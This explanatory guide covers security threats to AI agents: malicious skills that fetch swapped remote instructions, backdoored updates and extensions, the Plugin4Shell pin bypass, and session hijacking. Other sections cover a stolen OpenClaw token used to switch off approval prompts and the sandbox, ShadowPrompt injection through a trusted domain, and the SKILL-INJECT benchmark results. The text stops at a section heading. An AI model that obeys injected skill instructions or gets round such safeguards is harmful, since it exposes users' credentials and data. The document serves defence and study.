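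Privacy settings can limit what a scan checks. VirusTotal describes an experimental OpenClaw plugin that checks files as they arrive on the computer. By default, it sends only the hashes of instruction files such as SKILL.md, so that private text stays on the machine. A hash lookup can't assess a file that VirusTotal has never seen, so "no result" for a new file means that VirusTotal hasn't checked it and the user still needs to read it.

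## Controlling what changes after installation

A review or scan covers a package as it was on one day, but an agent may use it for months. In that time, a harmless package can become dangerous in three ways. Someone can rewrite an outside page that the package relies on. The publisher, or whoever has taken over the publisher's account, can release a malicious update. The agent's installer can also fetch code that differs from the version the user or marketplace approved.

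### A page that changes

In June 2026, AIR tested a changed page on real users. It wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which interviewed users about their brand and then built a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR says the preparation took less than an hour.

The Hacker News (2026) describes how AIR made the skill look trustworthy. The company submitted it as a pull request (a proposed change that a project's owner can accept or reject) to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The owner merged it after a few days, so the skill shared the repository's stars. AIR also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, as well as those that skills.sh uses.

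The file contained no malicious command for them to find. Hoppe read it on GitHub, where it was still available on September 23. Before starting the interview, the agent had to consult the documentation for Stitch's software development kit, treat it as the "ground truth", install the kit if it was missing, and keep the technical details from the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new product whose documentation changes often. Only the address was wrong, because it belonged to AIR, not Google.

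At first, the address led to Google's real documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. Because the skill's own files never changed, a second scan of them would have found nothing new.

Other sources support parts of AIR's account. Hoppe found the pull request, its review and the skill on GitHub. The Hacker News reports that the scanners examine only the submitted files, and that others have independently demonstrated this limitation. Three weeks before AIR published, the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

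AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000 agents and for the claim that some of them ran on corporate accounts, and it was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills. AIR's later article, *Plugin4Shell*, says the company "seized control" of those agents, but the experiment showed only that they ran AIR's script. A more harmful script could have done great damage on a computer where the agent had broad access, but AIR didn't test how many of the 26,000 agents had such access.

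### Malicious updates

An attacker who controls a package can also wait until people trust it and then change the package itself. Koi reported an early case in September 2025, a tool server called postmark-mcp that let agents send email. It used the name of Postmark, an email delivery company that had not published it. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, but the next added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week at the time.

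The agent's tool calls looked the same as before, and each email reached its recipient, so nothing in ordinary use would have alerted the user. Reading any of the first 15 versions would have shown only working, harmless code. The author later deleted the package from npm, but that didn't remove it from computers that already had it.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity described skills that followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Attackers copied real skills on skills.sh under slightly misspelt names and left the copies harmless while installations accumulated. Later they added instructions to collect login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and access tokens and send them to the attackers' servers. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that one family of these skills had more than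 1.7 million installations.

Zenity stresses that 1.7 million is the total number of installations, not the number of victims, since one person may account for several. An installation during the harmless period would have done no damage unless the user later updated the skill. The number of victims could therefore be far smaller, and nobody has published an estimate. Zenity sells security for agents and used the findings to promote a free tool that runs skills in a sandbox.

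It also found a skill that uninstalled Claude's built-in tool for creating skills and replaced it with a copycat without telling the user. The attackers had also reserved hundreds of package names and left them empty, presumably to fill them later. Within 12 hours, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills that Zenity had reported, but, as TechRadar notes, anyone who had installed one still has to delete it by hand.

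In both cases the attacker had published the package, but an attacker who breaks into a marketplace can alter a genuine package from a reputable company. On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed a modified copy of Anthropic's official Claude Code extension, an add-on that lets programmers use the agent inside their editor. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that someone had inserted 66 lines before the legitimate code. The modified copy was labeled version 2.1.313 and listed Anthropic as its publisher.

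The added code put the attacker's key on the computer's list of keys accepted for remote login and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. It also sent out details about the machine, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that seemed to hold passwords or keys. On most Macs and Windows computers, the login step would have failed because the extension lacked administrator rights. Cursor still told everyone who had installed the extension to clean their machines.

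Cursor says the malicious version reached at most 5,000 users in about 11 hours. Jenn Gile of OpenSourceMalware, which disclosed the compromise, warned that anyone whose Claude Code updated automatically could have received it. Anthropic released a clean version, 2.1.314, in two other marketplaces by the next day.

Some marketplaces make malicious updates easier. According to FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues*, the marketplace Orca Security studied scanned a skill when its author created it and again when it reached certain levels of popularity, so the author could change it between scans. Users had to update all their skills together and could not review each one or stay on a particular version.

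### Plugin4Shell

Pinning is the usual protection against malicious updates. The user or the marketplace fixes an installation to one reviewed version, so the author's later changes don't affect it.

Many marketplaces identify the reviewed version by a commit hash. Git, the program that most software projects use to track changes, saves each version of a project as a commit and gives it a 40-character hash based on its files and history. A reviewer can read one commit and write its hash in the marketplace's catalogue. The agent should then install exactly the files the reviewer read, even if the project has since changed, but the hash does not show whether those files are safe.

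In September 2026, AIR reported a flaw in this arrangement, which it named Plugin4Shell, in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four agents requested the pinned commit, but none checked that they had received it. Git can look up code by hash or by a name that the repository's owner chooses, so an owner could make a request for the approved commit return other code. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the pinned version.

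*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the missing check only requires the agent to look up the hash of the code now on the disk, compare it with the pin and stop if they differ.

Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless installed plugin could become malicious without the user clicking anything. The attacker did need control of the plugin's repository, which Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) says could come from an author who turns malicious, a stolen account, or a repository that has changed hands. AIR had earlier reported that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, were hijacked through their repositories. Both numbers are the company's own.

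AIR's headline says the flaw affected "millions of agents", which is a count of potential targets. The article suggests that fewer people were exposed. A marketplace could block the trick for every agent except Gemini CLI, which had a slightly different fault, by accepting only plugins from hosts that reject names that look like hashes. In practice that means GitHub, so plugins already hosted there were not open to the version of the attack that worked on the other agents.

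AIR told all four vendors in June. They responded very differently.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on June 16 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | Digital Matters found no fix in the public release notes as of September 27 |
| Gemini CLI | Google refused to fix it because it is retiring the program, and moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI |

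Claude Code and Codex users should run at least the versions in the table. Anyone still using Gemini CLI with plugins has a good reason to stop. Copilot users can look for a later release that mentions the check. Until they find one, they shouldn't treat a pin as sufficient, especially for a plugin hosted outside GitHub.

Accounts differ on whether agent plugins have reliable pinning. Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that Claude Code's marketplace offers no pinning by hash, and that a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the author's main branch at that moment. AIR describes pinning as the industry's standard answer to malicious updates. Digital Matters says a catalogue can pin an entry. If pinning is optional, both Red Hat's and AIR's descriptions could be true of different plugins. Users who want this protection have to check that their plugin's entry includes a hash.

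### Keeping the reviewed version

The most direct way to avoid unwanted changes is to keep a local copy. After reviewing a skill, the user saves the whole folder and installs from that copy, so the author's later changes don't reach her. This takes almost no effort for a few skills, but she has to remember where the copy came from and look for important fixes herself.

Companies can keep one approved copy of each plugin for everyone to use. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* describes a product that acts as a company's own plugin marketplace and records which machines received which version, which helps if a plugin later turns out to be malicious. In May 2026, GitHub let administrators choose which plugin marketplaces their Copilot command-line users can access (GitHub, 2026). KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports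 that GitHub has since added a setting that allows skills, hooks and tool servers only through plugins, which closes some of the ways around an approved list.

A central collection needs staff to review requests, and developers who have to wait may look for another way to install what they want. A harmful plugin approved by mistake could also reach every developer in the company, because GitHub's system can install plugins automatically.

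Even a local copy can change, because the agent or another program may edit it. The user can detect this by recording a hash of every file when she reviews the package and checking the hashes again before the agent loads it. samy-blog proposes a scheme for this called Seal, which stores the hashes in one file and flags or blocks the plugin if anyone has changed a single byte, added a file or removed one.

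A check like this would expose a Plugin4Shell substitution because it examines the files on disk and doesn't rely on the installer's report. It wouldn't have helped with AIR's landing-page skill, whose files stayed the same. The hashes will also keep matching if the package was already malicious when the user recorded them and the original review missed it.

The list of hashes should be stored where the agent can't edit it, or a malicious package could update the list along with the files. A separate program should compare the hashes. Open Skill Index's *Awesome-copilot agent-supply-chain* shows a skill from a GitHub collection that records and compares hashes, but an agent that runs the check by following a skill could be misled by other text in its context. The main drawback of hashing is that every legitimate change also triggers an alarm, and someone who sees these alarms often may begin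 approving changes without looking at them.

### Updating by hand

A pinned package stays unchanged only if the agent's software doesn't replace it, so users should turn off automatic updates for third-party packages and install each new version manually. GitHub says a command in Copilot's command-line program updates a named plugin or, with an option, all installed plugins. Updating plugins by name gives users time to check what has changed in each one.

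Freezing software at one version also delays security fixes, and Plugin4Shell shows how serious that delay can be. Anthropic released its fix 93 days before AIR made the flaw public, so users whose Claude Code had updated were protected before most attackers could have heard of the flaw. Someone who had frozen the program in early June would still have been vulnerable in September, when anyone could read how the attack worked.

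Digital Matters found nine release notes for version 2.1.179, on topics such as dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed. None mentioned the fix, so reading them would not have shown her that the update was urgent. A policy of installing only updates the vendor labels as security fixes would have skipped this one.

It makes sense to keep the agent up to date but leave a skill alone until there is a reason to change it. The agent is a complex program in constant use, and its vendor regularly fixes flaws in it. Most skills are short texts that work just as well a year later.

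The October compromise complicates this advice, because the malicious package was the agent vendor's own extension. People who updated immediately were most at risk. Waiting a day would have avoided the malicious version, though it would also have delayed any genuine fix by a day. But a delay only works if somebody else discovers the attack in the meantime. A day might make no difference against skills like the ones Zenity found, whose authors were willing to wait.

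### Reviewing the differences

When the user does want a new version, she can use a comparison tool, usually called a diff, to see only the lines that differ from her saved copy instead of rereading the whole package. For postmark-mcp, the diff would have shown one new line with an unfamiliar email address.

Red Hat advises reviewers to read the change, not the author's description of it, particularly now that AI tools write convincing descriptions. Code that reads a credential file, encodes the contents and attaches them to a web address can look like an ordinary change to logging. Written instructions need the same attention. In Red Hat's example, a skill checks that a project's settings file has the right section. The malicious version adds a paragraph telling the agent to first read the user's cloud credentials, "for accurate environment detection", and send them to an outside address.

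The warning signs to look for in a new version are the same as in a first reading. Red Hat also suggests looking for forceful wording such as "always" or "regardless of", which an attacker may add to make the agent put the skill's instructions ahead of the user's request.

This work takes more than three hours a week for someone who has 20 packages with weekly updates and spends ten minutes on each update. Few people will keep that up, so most would do better to remove packages they rarely use and skip updates that offer nothing they need.

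Some differences are also hard to read because developers often combine and compress code before they publish it, so a small change to the original can alter much of the published file. In that case, the user can compare her download with a copy of the same version from the maker's site. If the two don't match, she shouldn't install her download until the maker explains why.

### Keeping instructions local

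Local copies, hashes and diffs cover only files on the user's computer, so they don't protect against a changed page like the one in AIR's experiment. The Hacker News notes that, for this reason, Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch external URLs.

The safest rule is to reject any skill that sends the agent elsewhere for instructions. If the user needs the skill, she can read the outside page, save it in the skill's folder and replace the link with the saved file's name. She should do the same with any script that the page would have the agent download. She should also block the agent's access to the old address, in case another part of the skill leads there.

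A saved page goes out of date. The stated reason in AIR's skill for consulting the documentation each time was that the programming kit was "still new and evolving". An agent using an old copy may run commands that no longer work or install a version with a known flaw. The user therefore has to fetch the page again and compare it with her saved copy, as she would with any other update.

Changes to remote tool servers are harder to control. Red Hat points out that the operator can change what such a server returns without altering the plugin that connects to it. Reviewers therefore have no new version to compare. The agent software could check that the tools' descriptions still match those the user approved, but it can't check results this way because the server is meant to return new information.

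Some makers also publish a version of their server that users can run on their own computers. Users can pin and compare that version like other code, but they have to maintain it, and it may still send data to the maker. If there is only a remote server, pinning the plugin keeps the address the agent contacts from changing, but users have to trust the operator for everything else.

### What a signature proves

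A valid digital signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, so it can't replace the work of checking every change. Provenance adds signed evidence of which build system produced a package and from which source.

Anyone who copies a developer's permanent publishing key can publish under that developer's name. Red Hat explains two newer methods that avoid such keys. With trusted publishing, npm and PyPI accept a short-lived token tied to one repository and one automated workflow. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues certificates that expire quickly and records every signature in a public log.

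In May 2026, attackers published malicious software that passed these checks. SC Media's *‘Mini’ Shai-Hulud attack compromises hundreds of npm, PyPI packages* attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. The affected packages all carried code that stole developers' credentials, and some came from the AI company Mistral and from TanStack, a family of widely used programming tools. Related malware plants hooks in the settings of AI agents, where they can remain after the package is removed.

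The attackers got their own code to run inside the projects' automated build systems, took the short-lived publishing tokens there, and published as the projects themselves without forging any signatures. The malicious packages therefore came with valid provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering. The provenance correctly identified the build systems but couldn't show that someone else was controlling them.

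Without breaking into anything, an attacker can publish a skill with a misspelt name and sign it with their own account, and the signature will be valid. The signature shows who published the file, which helps only if the user already knows whose signature to expect and has some reason to trust that publisher.

Signatures still stop some attacks. If Cursor's marketplace or the user's editor had required Anthropic's signature on the extension, the 66 added lines should have made the check fail, unless the attacker also had Anthropic's signing key. Provenance can also expose a package that an attacker built on a private computer and uploaded with a stolen password.

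Most agent packages currently offer neither code signing nor provenance records. Red Hat says Claude Code's marketplace has no code signing, and according to the skill on Open Skill Index, agent plugins have no equivalent of npm's provenance records. A tool server published through npm or PyPI may have such records. A user who finds them can confirm that the package came from the expected project, but should still read the changes as carefully as she would without them.

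## Protecting the session from hijacking and impersonation

Pinned packages and careful updates don't help if someone else can give the agent orders or answer in its place. An attacker may be able to do this without a malicious package by getting into a session, which is an ongoing connection or login that software treats as belonging to one user.

In news reports, "hijacking" refers to several attacks that work differently and need different remedies. Logging out, for example, ends some of them but not others.

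| Attack | What the attacker does | Does logging out or replacing the token help? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a connection | Sends requests to a tool server under the user's session ID | Not for long, if the server's next ID is just as predictable |
| Stealing a login or token | Copies the secret that proves who the user is, then acts as the user | Yes, unless malware on the computer steals the new one too |
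| Using a trusted browser component | Has a web page pass a prompt to the assistant as if the user had typed it | No, because the attack works again once she logs back in |
| Impersonation | Poses as the assistant or its maker and persuades the user to do something | Only if she has already given away a login or run a malicious program |

### Predictable session IDs

JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes a way to take over the connection between an agent and a tool server. The flaw was in oatpp-mcp, which lets applications built with the Oat++ web framework act as MCP tool servers.

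One tool server may work for many agents at once, so it has to keep their conversations separate. When an agent's MCP client connects, the server opens a channel for sending answers and gives the client a session ID. The client includes this ID in the address of every request, and the server sends each answer down the channel that matches the ID, no matter who sent the request.

A session ID should be impossible to guess, but oatpp-mcp used the memory address of the server's session record as the ID. When a session ends, its address becomes free, and a later session may get the same one. An attacker could open and close many sessions, save their IDs, and wait for the server to give one of those IDs to somebody else.

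The attacker could then send requests under the victim's ID. The server sent the answers to the victim's client, along with the answers to her own requests. Most clients accept an answer only if its number matches a request they are waiting on, but many number their requests in order from a low number, so an attacker could try low numbers until one matched.

JFrog demonstrated this with Claude and a test server that supplied the names of Python packages. The user asked for an image-processing package. Meanwhile, the attacker used the user's session ID to request a different, malicious package from the server. Claude showed the user the answer to the attacker's request and dropped the real one. The attacker had not altered the model or the user's question, and the answer came from the server the user had chosen to connect to.

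In this attack, the attacker can add answers to the session but can't read the user's answers, because the server sends every answer to the user's client. The attacker also needs a server that will produce something harmful on request, so one that recommends software would be much more useful than one that only returns tide tables.

The attack also worked only if the server was running oatpp-mcp with HTTP and server-sent events, an older way of keeping a channel open for answers, and the attacker could reach it over the network. A tool server that exchanges data directly with an agent on the same computer was not exposed. JFrog's advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10. JFrog describes a demonstration but no attacks on real users.

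The main fix is for the server to generate each session ID from at least 128 random bits. A 128-bit ID has 2^128 possible values, and an attacker looking for a particular one would have to try half of them on average. At a billion guesses a second, that would take about 5 × 10^21 years. If a million sessions were open and the attacker could use any of them, finding one would still take about 10^16 years.

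A long session ID isn't enough to prevent hijacking. The IDs in oatpp-mcp were 64-bit numbers, and finding a random 64-bit number at the same rate would take about 290 years. The attacker didn't have to search because the server reused old numbers.

JFrog also recommends that developers make clients use unpredictable request numbers, reject any answer that doesn't match, and let sessions expire. The October 2025 advisory listed every version of oatpp-mcp as affected and offered no mitigation, so anyone running a server built on it should look for a later release that changes how it creates IDs. Until one is available, they can run the server on the same machine as the agent with a direct connection, or block strangers from reaching it over the network.

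A user would probably notice a problem only if an answer didn't fit her question or she couldn't find a package's name in any source she trusts. The activity log wouldn't help much, because it would show the agent calling the right tool.

A random session ID can still leak because it is part of a web address, and many servers log the addresses that clients request. A server can guard against this by also requiring a login with each request and checking that the login belongs to that session. Neither random IDs nor login checks help if the server's operator is sending false answers.

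### The OpenClaw control token

A server uses a session ID to identify which conversation a request belongs to. A token is a secret that proves the sender is allowed to make the request, so someone who steals a token can often do whatever its owner can.

The owner of an OpenClaw assistant manages it through a control page in her browser. The page uses a stored token to log in to the gateway, OpenClaw's central process. In early 2026, the security company depthfirst found that a single link could make the page leak this token. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces the leak to three steps that were harmless separately: the page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address immediately, and sent the token as part of the connection. If the link contained the address of an attacker's server, the attacker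 received the token.

Most people ran OpenClaw on their own computer and didn't expose it to the internet, but a stranger with the token could still reach it through the owner's browser, which ran on the same computer. Browsers normally stop one website from interacting freely with another, but they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, the two-way connections that OpenClaw uses. The program receiving a WebSocket connection has to check which site it came from. OpenClaw didn't, so a malicious page could connect to the assistant when the owner visited it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) confirms that installations closed to outside connections were vulnerable.

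The token also gave access to the safety settings. In depthfirst's demonstration, the page used it to turn off the prompts that ask the owner to approve dangerous commands, and to move commands out of the sandbox and onto the computer itself. The page could then run any command. The attack took milliseconds, and the victim only had to visit the page. depthfirst describes the approval prompts as OpenClaw's default, which conflicts with OpenClaw's documentation, but even an owner who had turned on every protection would have lost them, because the stolen token could turn them off.

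The owner might have noticed a control page opening by itself, an unfamiliar gateway address, or changes she hadn't made to the approval and sandbox settings, but by then the attacker could already have run a command.

Every version up to 2026.1.24-1 has the flaw. The update makes the control page ask the owner before it connects to a new gateway, and she should refuse any address she doesn't recognise. Anyone still on an old version is an easy target because two public write-ups describe the flaw, and the official US record links to both (NIST, 2026).

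Updating doesn't cancel a token that an attacker already has, so depthfirst advises owners to replace the token if they suspect a leak. depthfirst mentions only the new question in its description of the update and doesn't say whether the gateway now checks which site is connecting. If the gateway doesn't, a malicious page could still use a token that an attacker got some other way.

### Stolen logins

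Criminals more often steal logins with ordinary malware. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic warned some Claude users that infostealers had copied their login sessions. After a user logs in, the website gives her browser a session token so that she doesn't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies the token appears to be logged in already, so the attackers didn't have to guess passwords or intercept login codes, as Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) explains. Two-factor authentication doesn't stop this because the user has already completed it.

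*Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes more of the warning, in which Anthropic said the recipients' computers were probably infected, perhaps for some time. Anthropic had no reason to believe that the malware was related to Claude, and phones and tablets did not seem to be involved. According to SOCRadar, one recipient later blamed a cracked game for the infection.

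A malicious skill could lead to the same kind of theft. Anthropic identified several infostealers, including Atomic Stealer, which ClawHavoc installed on Macs. Paubox quotes the warning as saying Atomic Stealer turned up on only "a small number of Macs", however. The others, such as Lumma and RedLine, run on Windows.

The attackers used the stolen sessions to consume usage the victims had paid for. Presumably they could also have read old conversations, which may contain source code or private documents. The most likely signs of a hijacked session are therefore usage the account's owner can't explain and purchases she didn't make. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* tells readers to watch for unexpected "gift" confirmations, remove saved payment cards and log out of all devices.

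Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved cards and refunded unauthorised charges. Signing out makes the stolen token useless, but if the malware is still on the computer, it can copy the next token as soon as the user logs in. Users therefore have to remove the malware first. Anthropic advises them to then secure the email account they use for Claude by changing its password, signing out its other devices and turning on two-factor authentication. Someone who controls that email account may be able to use it to get back into other accounts.

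The same malware takes other logins too, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) notes.

*AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that a criminal group known as UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other groups. Google's researchers also found a server that attackers were using to sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. A stolen key may go unused until someone buys it, so a few weeks without misuse after an infection don't show that the key is safe.

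### A hijacked coding assistant

In September 2026, Google's security firm Mandiant reported in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that an attacker had taken over a developer's coding assistant. The victim was a software company, which Mandiant doesn't name. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

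While the attacker controlled the session, the assistant recommended software the attacker had poisoned, and someone accepted the recommendation. The attacker then used the developer's session to install an infostealer through a malicious PyPI package. The attacker also stole GitHub OAuth tokens, which let a program act on a GitHub account without its password.

Next, the attacker released Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself), across about 100 of the company's internal code repositories. The worm stole secrets stored there and the source code of the company's products. The attacker also poisoned a package published under the company's name. Another employee installed the package, which caused a second infection.

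Mandiant hasn't said publicly when this happened or how the attacker took over the session. The attacker might have stolen a login, as in the Claude cases, or exploited a flaw in the connection or in an extension, and each would need a different fix. It's also unclear from the published account whether the attacker caused the assistant to make the recommendation, or who accepted it. The case is good evidence of how much damage can follow a takeover, but other companies can't learn from it how to prevent one.

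Mandiant recommends three controls for companies whose developers use AI assistants:

- Check any package an assistant recommends against an approved list and a cryptographic checksum, which is a hash of the approved file.
- Keep API keys, long-lived tokens and other secrets where extensions can't read them directly.
- Download packages only through an internal repository that the company controls.

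All three limit what an attacker can do after taking over a session. An approved list would probably have stopped the first malicious package, since nobody would have had a reason to approve it. It might not have stopped the second, because that package carried the company's name. A checksum would have exposed the change if someone had recorded one from a clean version.

Moving secrets matters because malware searches the places where they are usually stored. The Hacker News mentions a Shai-Hulud variant, from a separate campaign, that searches 469 locations for credentials, including AI tools' files.

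A developer in this position might notice the assistant recommending a package that nobody on the team has heard of, or requests in the session history that she didn't make. Simultaneous changes to dozens of repositories would be a much clearer sign, but by then the worm would already be spreading. Ending the session would not cancel the GitHub tokens, so the company would have to revoke those separately.

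### ShadowPrompt

An attacker can also control an assistant without its login, by finding a web page the assistant trusts and making that page send it a prompt. Oren Yomtov of Koi Security found a way to do this in Claude's Chrome extension, which had more than three million users. The extension can open and read web pages and act on them for the user. The Hacker News (2026) reported the flaw in March as ShadowPrompt.

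The extension accepted prompts from any page on claude.ai or its subdomains, such as a-cdn.claude.ai. Anthropic had built this feature for a demonstration that introduces new users to the extension. But a-cdn.claude.ai hosted a CAPTCHA (a test that distinguishes people from bots) made by another company, Arkose Labs. An old version of the CAPTCHA was still online, and it had a flaw that let any website run code inside it.

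A malicious page could load the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and use it to run the attacker's code, which sent a prompt to the extension. The prompt came from a claude.ai address, so Claude received it as a request from the user.

Defences that teach a model to distrust web pages would not have helped here, because the attacker's text reached Claude as the user's own message rather than on a page or in a tool result. A model that ranks the user above outside sources would have given the text the user's higher rank.

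Koi Security says an attacker could have read the victim's files on Google Drive, exported her conversations with the assistant or sent emails in her name. In its demonstration, a malicious website stole a lasting access token for the victim's Google account. The extension had three million users, but Koi Security doesn't report any real attacks.

Yomtov reported the flaw on December 26, 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On January 15, 2026, Anthropic changed the extension to accept prompts only from the exact address claude.ai. It closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions of the extension would remain exposed as long as the faulty CAPTCHA was online. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA on February 19.

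Users can check the extension's version number on Chrome's extensions page, and it should be 1.0.41 or higher. Yomtov's statement that the victim "sees nothing" is true of the invisible frame, but the prompt appeared in the extension's sidebar. A request there that the user didn't type would have been a clear sign of the attack, though easy to miss because the attacker could have Claude work in background tabs. Unfamiliar messages in the user's sent mail would be another sign. Updating the extension won't cancel a Google account token that an attacker has already obtained, so users also have to remove any access they don't recognise in their Google settings.

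The fix still leaves the extension trusting claude.ai itself, so a similar flaw on that site could allow the same attack. Cloud Security Alliance advises companies that an extension's security depends on every web address it trusts, including pages that run another company's code. Few users can check all of those addresses, but they can limit what an attacker could reach through a future flaw by keeping the extension in a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to their email or bank.

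### Fake assistants and pages on real domains

Some attackers target the user instead of the assistant. Hackread's *Fake Anthropic Sites Deliver Fileless Infostealer to Claude Code Users* describes fake Anthropic websites discovered by the security company Cyderes. The attackers manipulated search results so that people trying Claude Code for the first time would find the sites, which delivered an infostealer. The targets included teachers and small business owners, who rarely have a security team.

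Someone who checks the web address carefully can avoid these sites, but the check fails when the malicious page is on the AI company's real domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft let users publish what they make with an assistant, and Anthropic calls these pages artifacts. ESET found criminals using such features to publish fake installation instructions, a technique it calls AI-fix.

In one case, a Google advertisement for Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, led to an artifact on claude.ai that told visitors to paste a command into Terminal. The command installed an infostealer. Other pages offered 7-Zip for Macs or help with Windows-formatted disks. The pages carried labels such as "user-generated" and "unverified", but ESET says people often miss or ignore these on a domain they trust.

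Attackers can also use shared conversations to impersonate a trusted company. TechRadar's *'This marks a sophisticated evolution'* reports that the security company Trend Micro found fake Apple Support chats on claude.ai, which criminals promoted through Google ads. Visitors see what looks like help from Apple on Anthropic's website, but a stranger arranged the conversation.

SecuriTricks' *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* (2026) describes a seven-week campaign between April and June 2026. The attackers used 106 web hosts and advertisements that imitated Claude, Codex, Cursor and other developer tools. They first put their pages on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and later moved to shared chats on claude.ai. The campaign had more than 2,000 victims, about two-thirds of them in the Asia-Pacific region. That total includes people who saw the earlier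 GitLab pages, so it overstates how many were fooled by a claude.ai address.

Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the malicious chats. This removes reported pages, but criminals can open new accounts and publish more, and the same trick works on other companies' sites.

A page that asks the visitor to paste a command into Terminal is a warning sign, especially if she reached it through an advertisement. Genuine programs, including Homebrew, also offer installation commands to paste, so she should get the command from the maker's own documentation, reached by typing the address or using a bookmark. A shared chat or artifact deserves no more trust than any other stranger's web page, even if the address bar shows a domain she trusts. If she has already run a command from a suspicious page, closing the page won't help, and she should treat the computer as infected.

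Emails from an AI company need similar care. In its genuine warning about stolen sessions, Anthropic told users they would have to log in again and re-enter their card details, which a scammer would also ask them to do. A user who gets such an email can ignore its links and open Claude from her own bookmark to check whether she has been signed out. Ignoring the links does no harm if the email is real.

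## Testing whether an agent refuses malicious instructions

Some malicious instructions will still reach the agent despite reviews, scans and controlled updates. To measure how often the agent obeys them, researchers can give it a skill that contains a malicious instruction, assign it an ordinary task in an isolated environment and check what it did. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the injected instruction.

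A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the agent recognised the attack. The agent may refuse legitimate instructions as well, fail at tasks in general, or never open the file that contains the attack.

### How SKILL-INJECT works

*SKILL-INJECT*, published by Schmotz and colleagues in February 2026, pairs malicious instructions with ordinary user tasks in 202 test cases. The cases are built from 23 skills for work such as document editing, machine learning and payments. The instruction is obviously harmful in 76 cases, while in the other 126, whether it is harmful depends on the context.

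Each test runs in an isolated container that holds only the files the task needs. The agent receives the user's request and the poisoned skill. When it finishes, a separate language model examines its answer, the files it left behind and a log of every command it ran. This model decides whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. The log is the most important evidence, because an agent that was tricked into stealing data may report that it made a backup.

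As with the backup line in the PowerPoint skill, the team ran the context-dependent cases with a policy that approved the action, with one that forbade it, and with no policy. The team counted an attack as successful if the agent obeyed when the policy forbade the action or when there was no policy.

The table shows the share of runs in which each model carried out the context-dependent instruction. The last column shows how often each model completed the user's own task when there was no policy.

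| Model | No policy | Action forbidden | Action approved | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% | 96.1% |
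| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 41.0% | 58.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 33.1% | 57.6% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% | 89.6% |

With no policy, the rate ranged from 8.6% for Haiku 4.5 to 67.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's text gives 41% and 79% for the same two models, but its detailed results don't support those figures. The figures below come from the paper's tables, which also differ from the text on scripts and descriptions.

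Forbidding the actions in the system prompt lowered the rate for ten of the eleven models. For GPT-5.2 it fell from 30.2% to 6.5%, so it is well worth writing down where files may go. But Gemini 3 Flash still carried out more than half of the prohibited actions.

### Why refusing everything is also a failure

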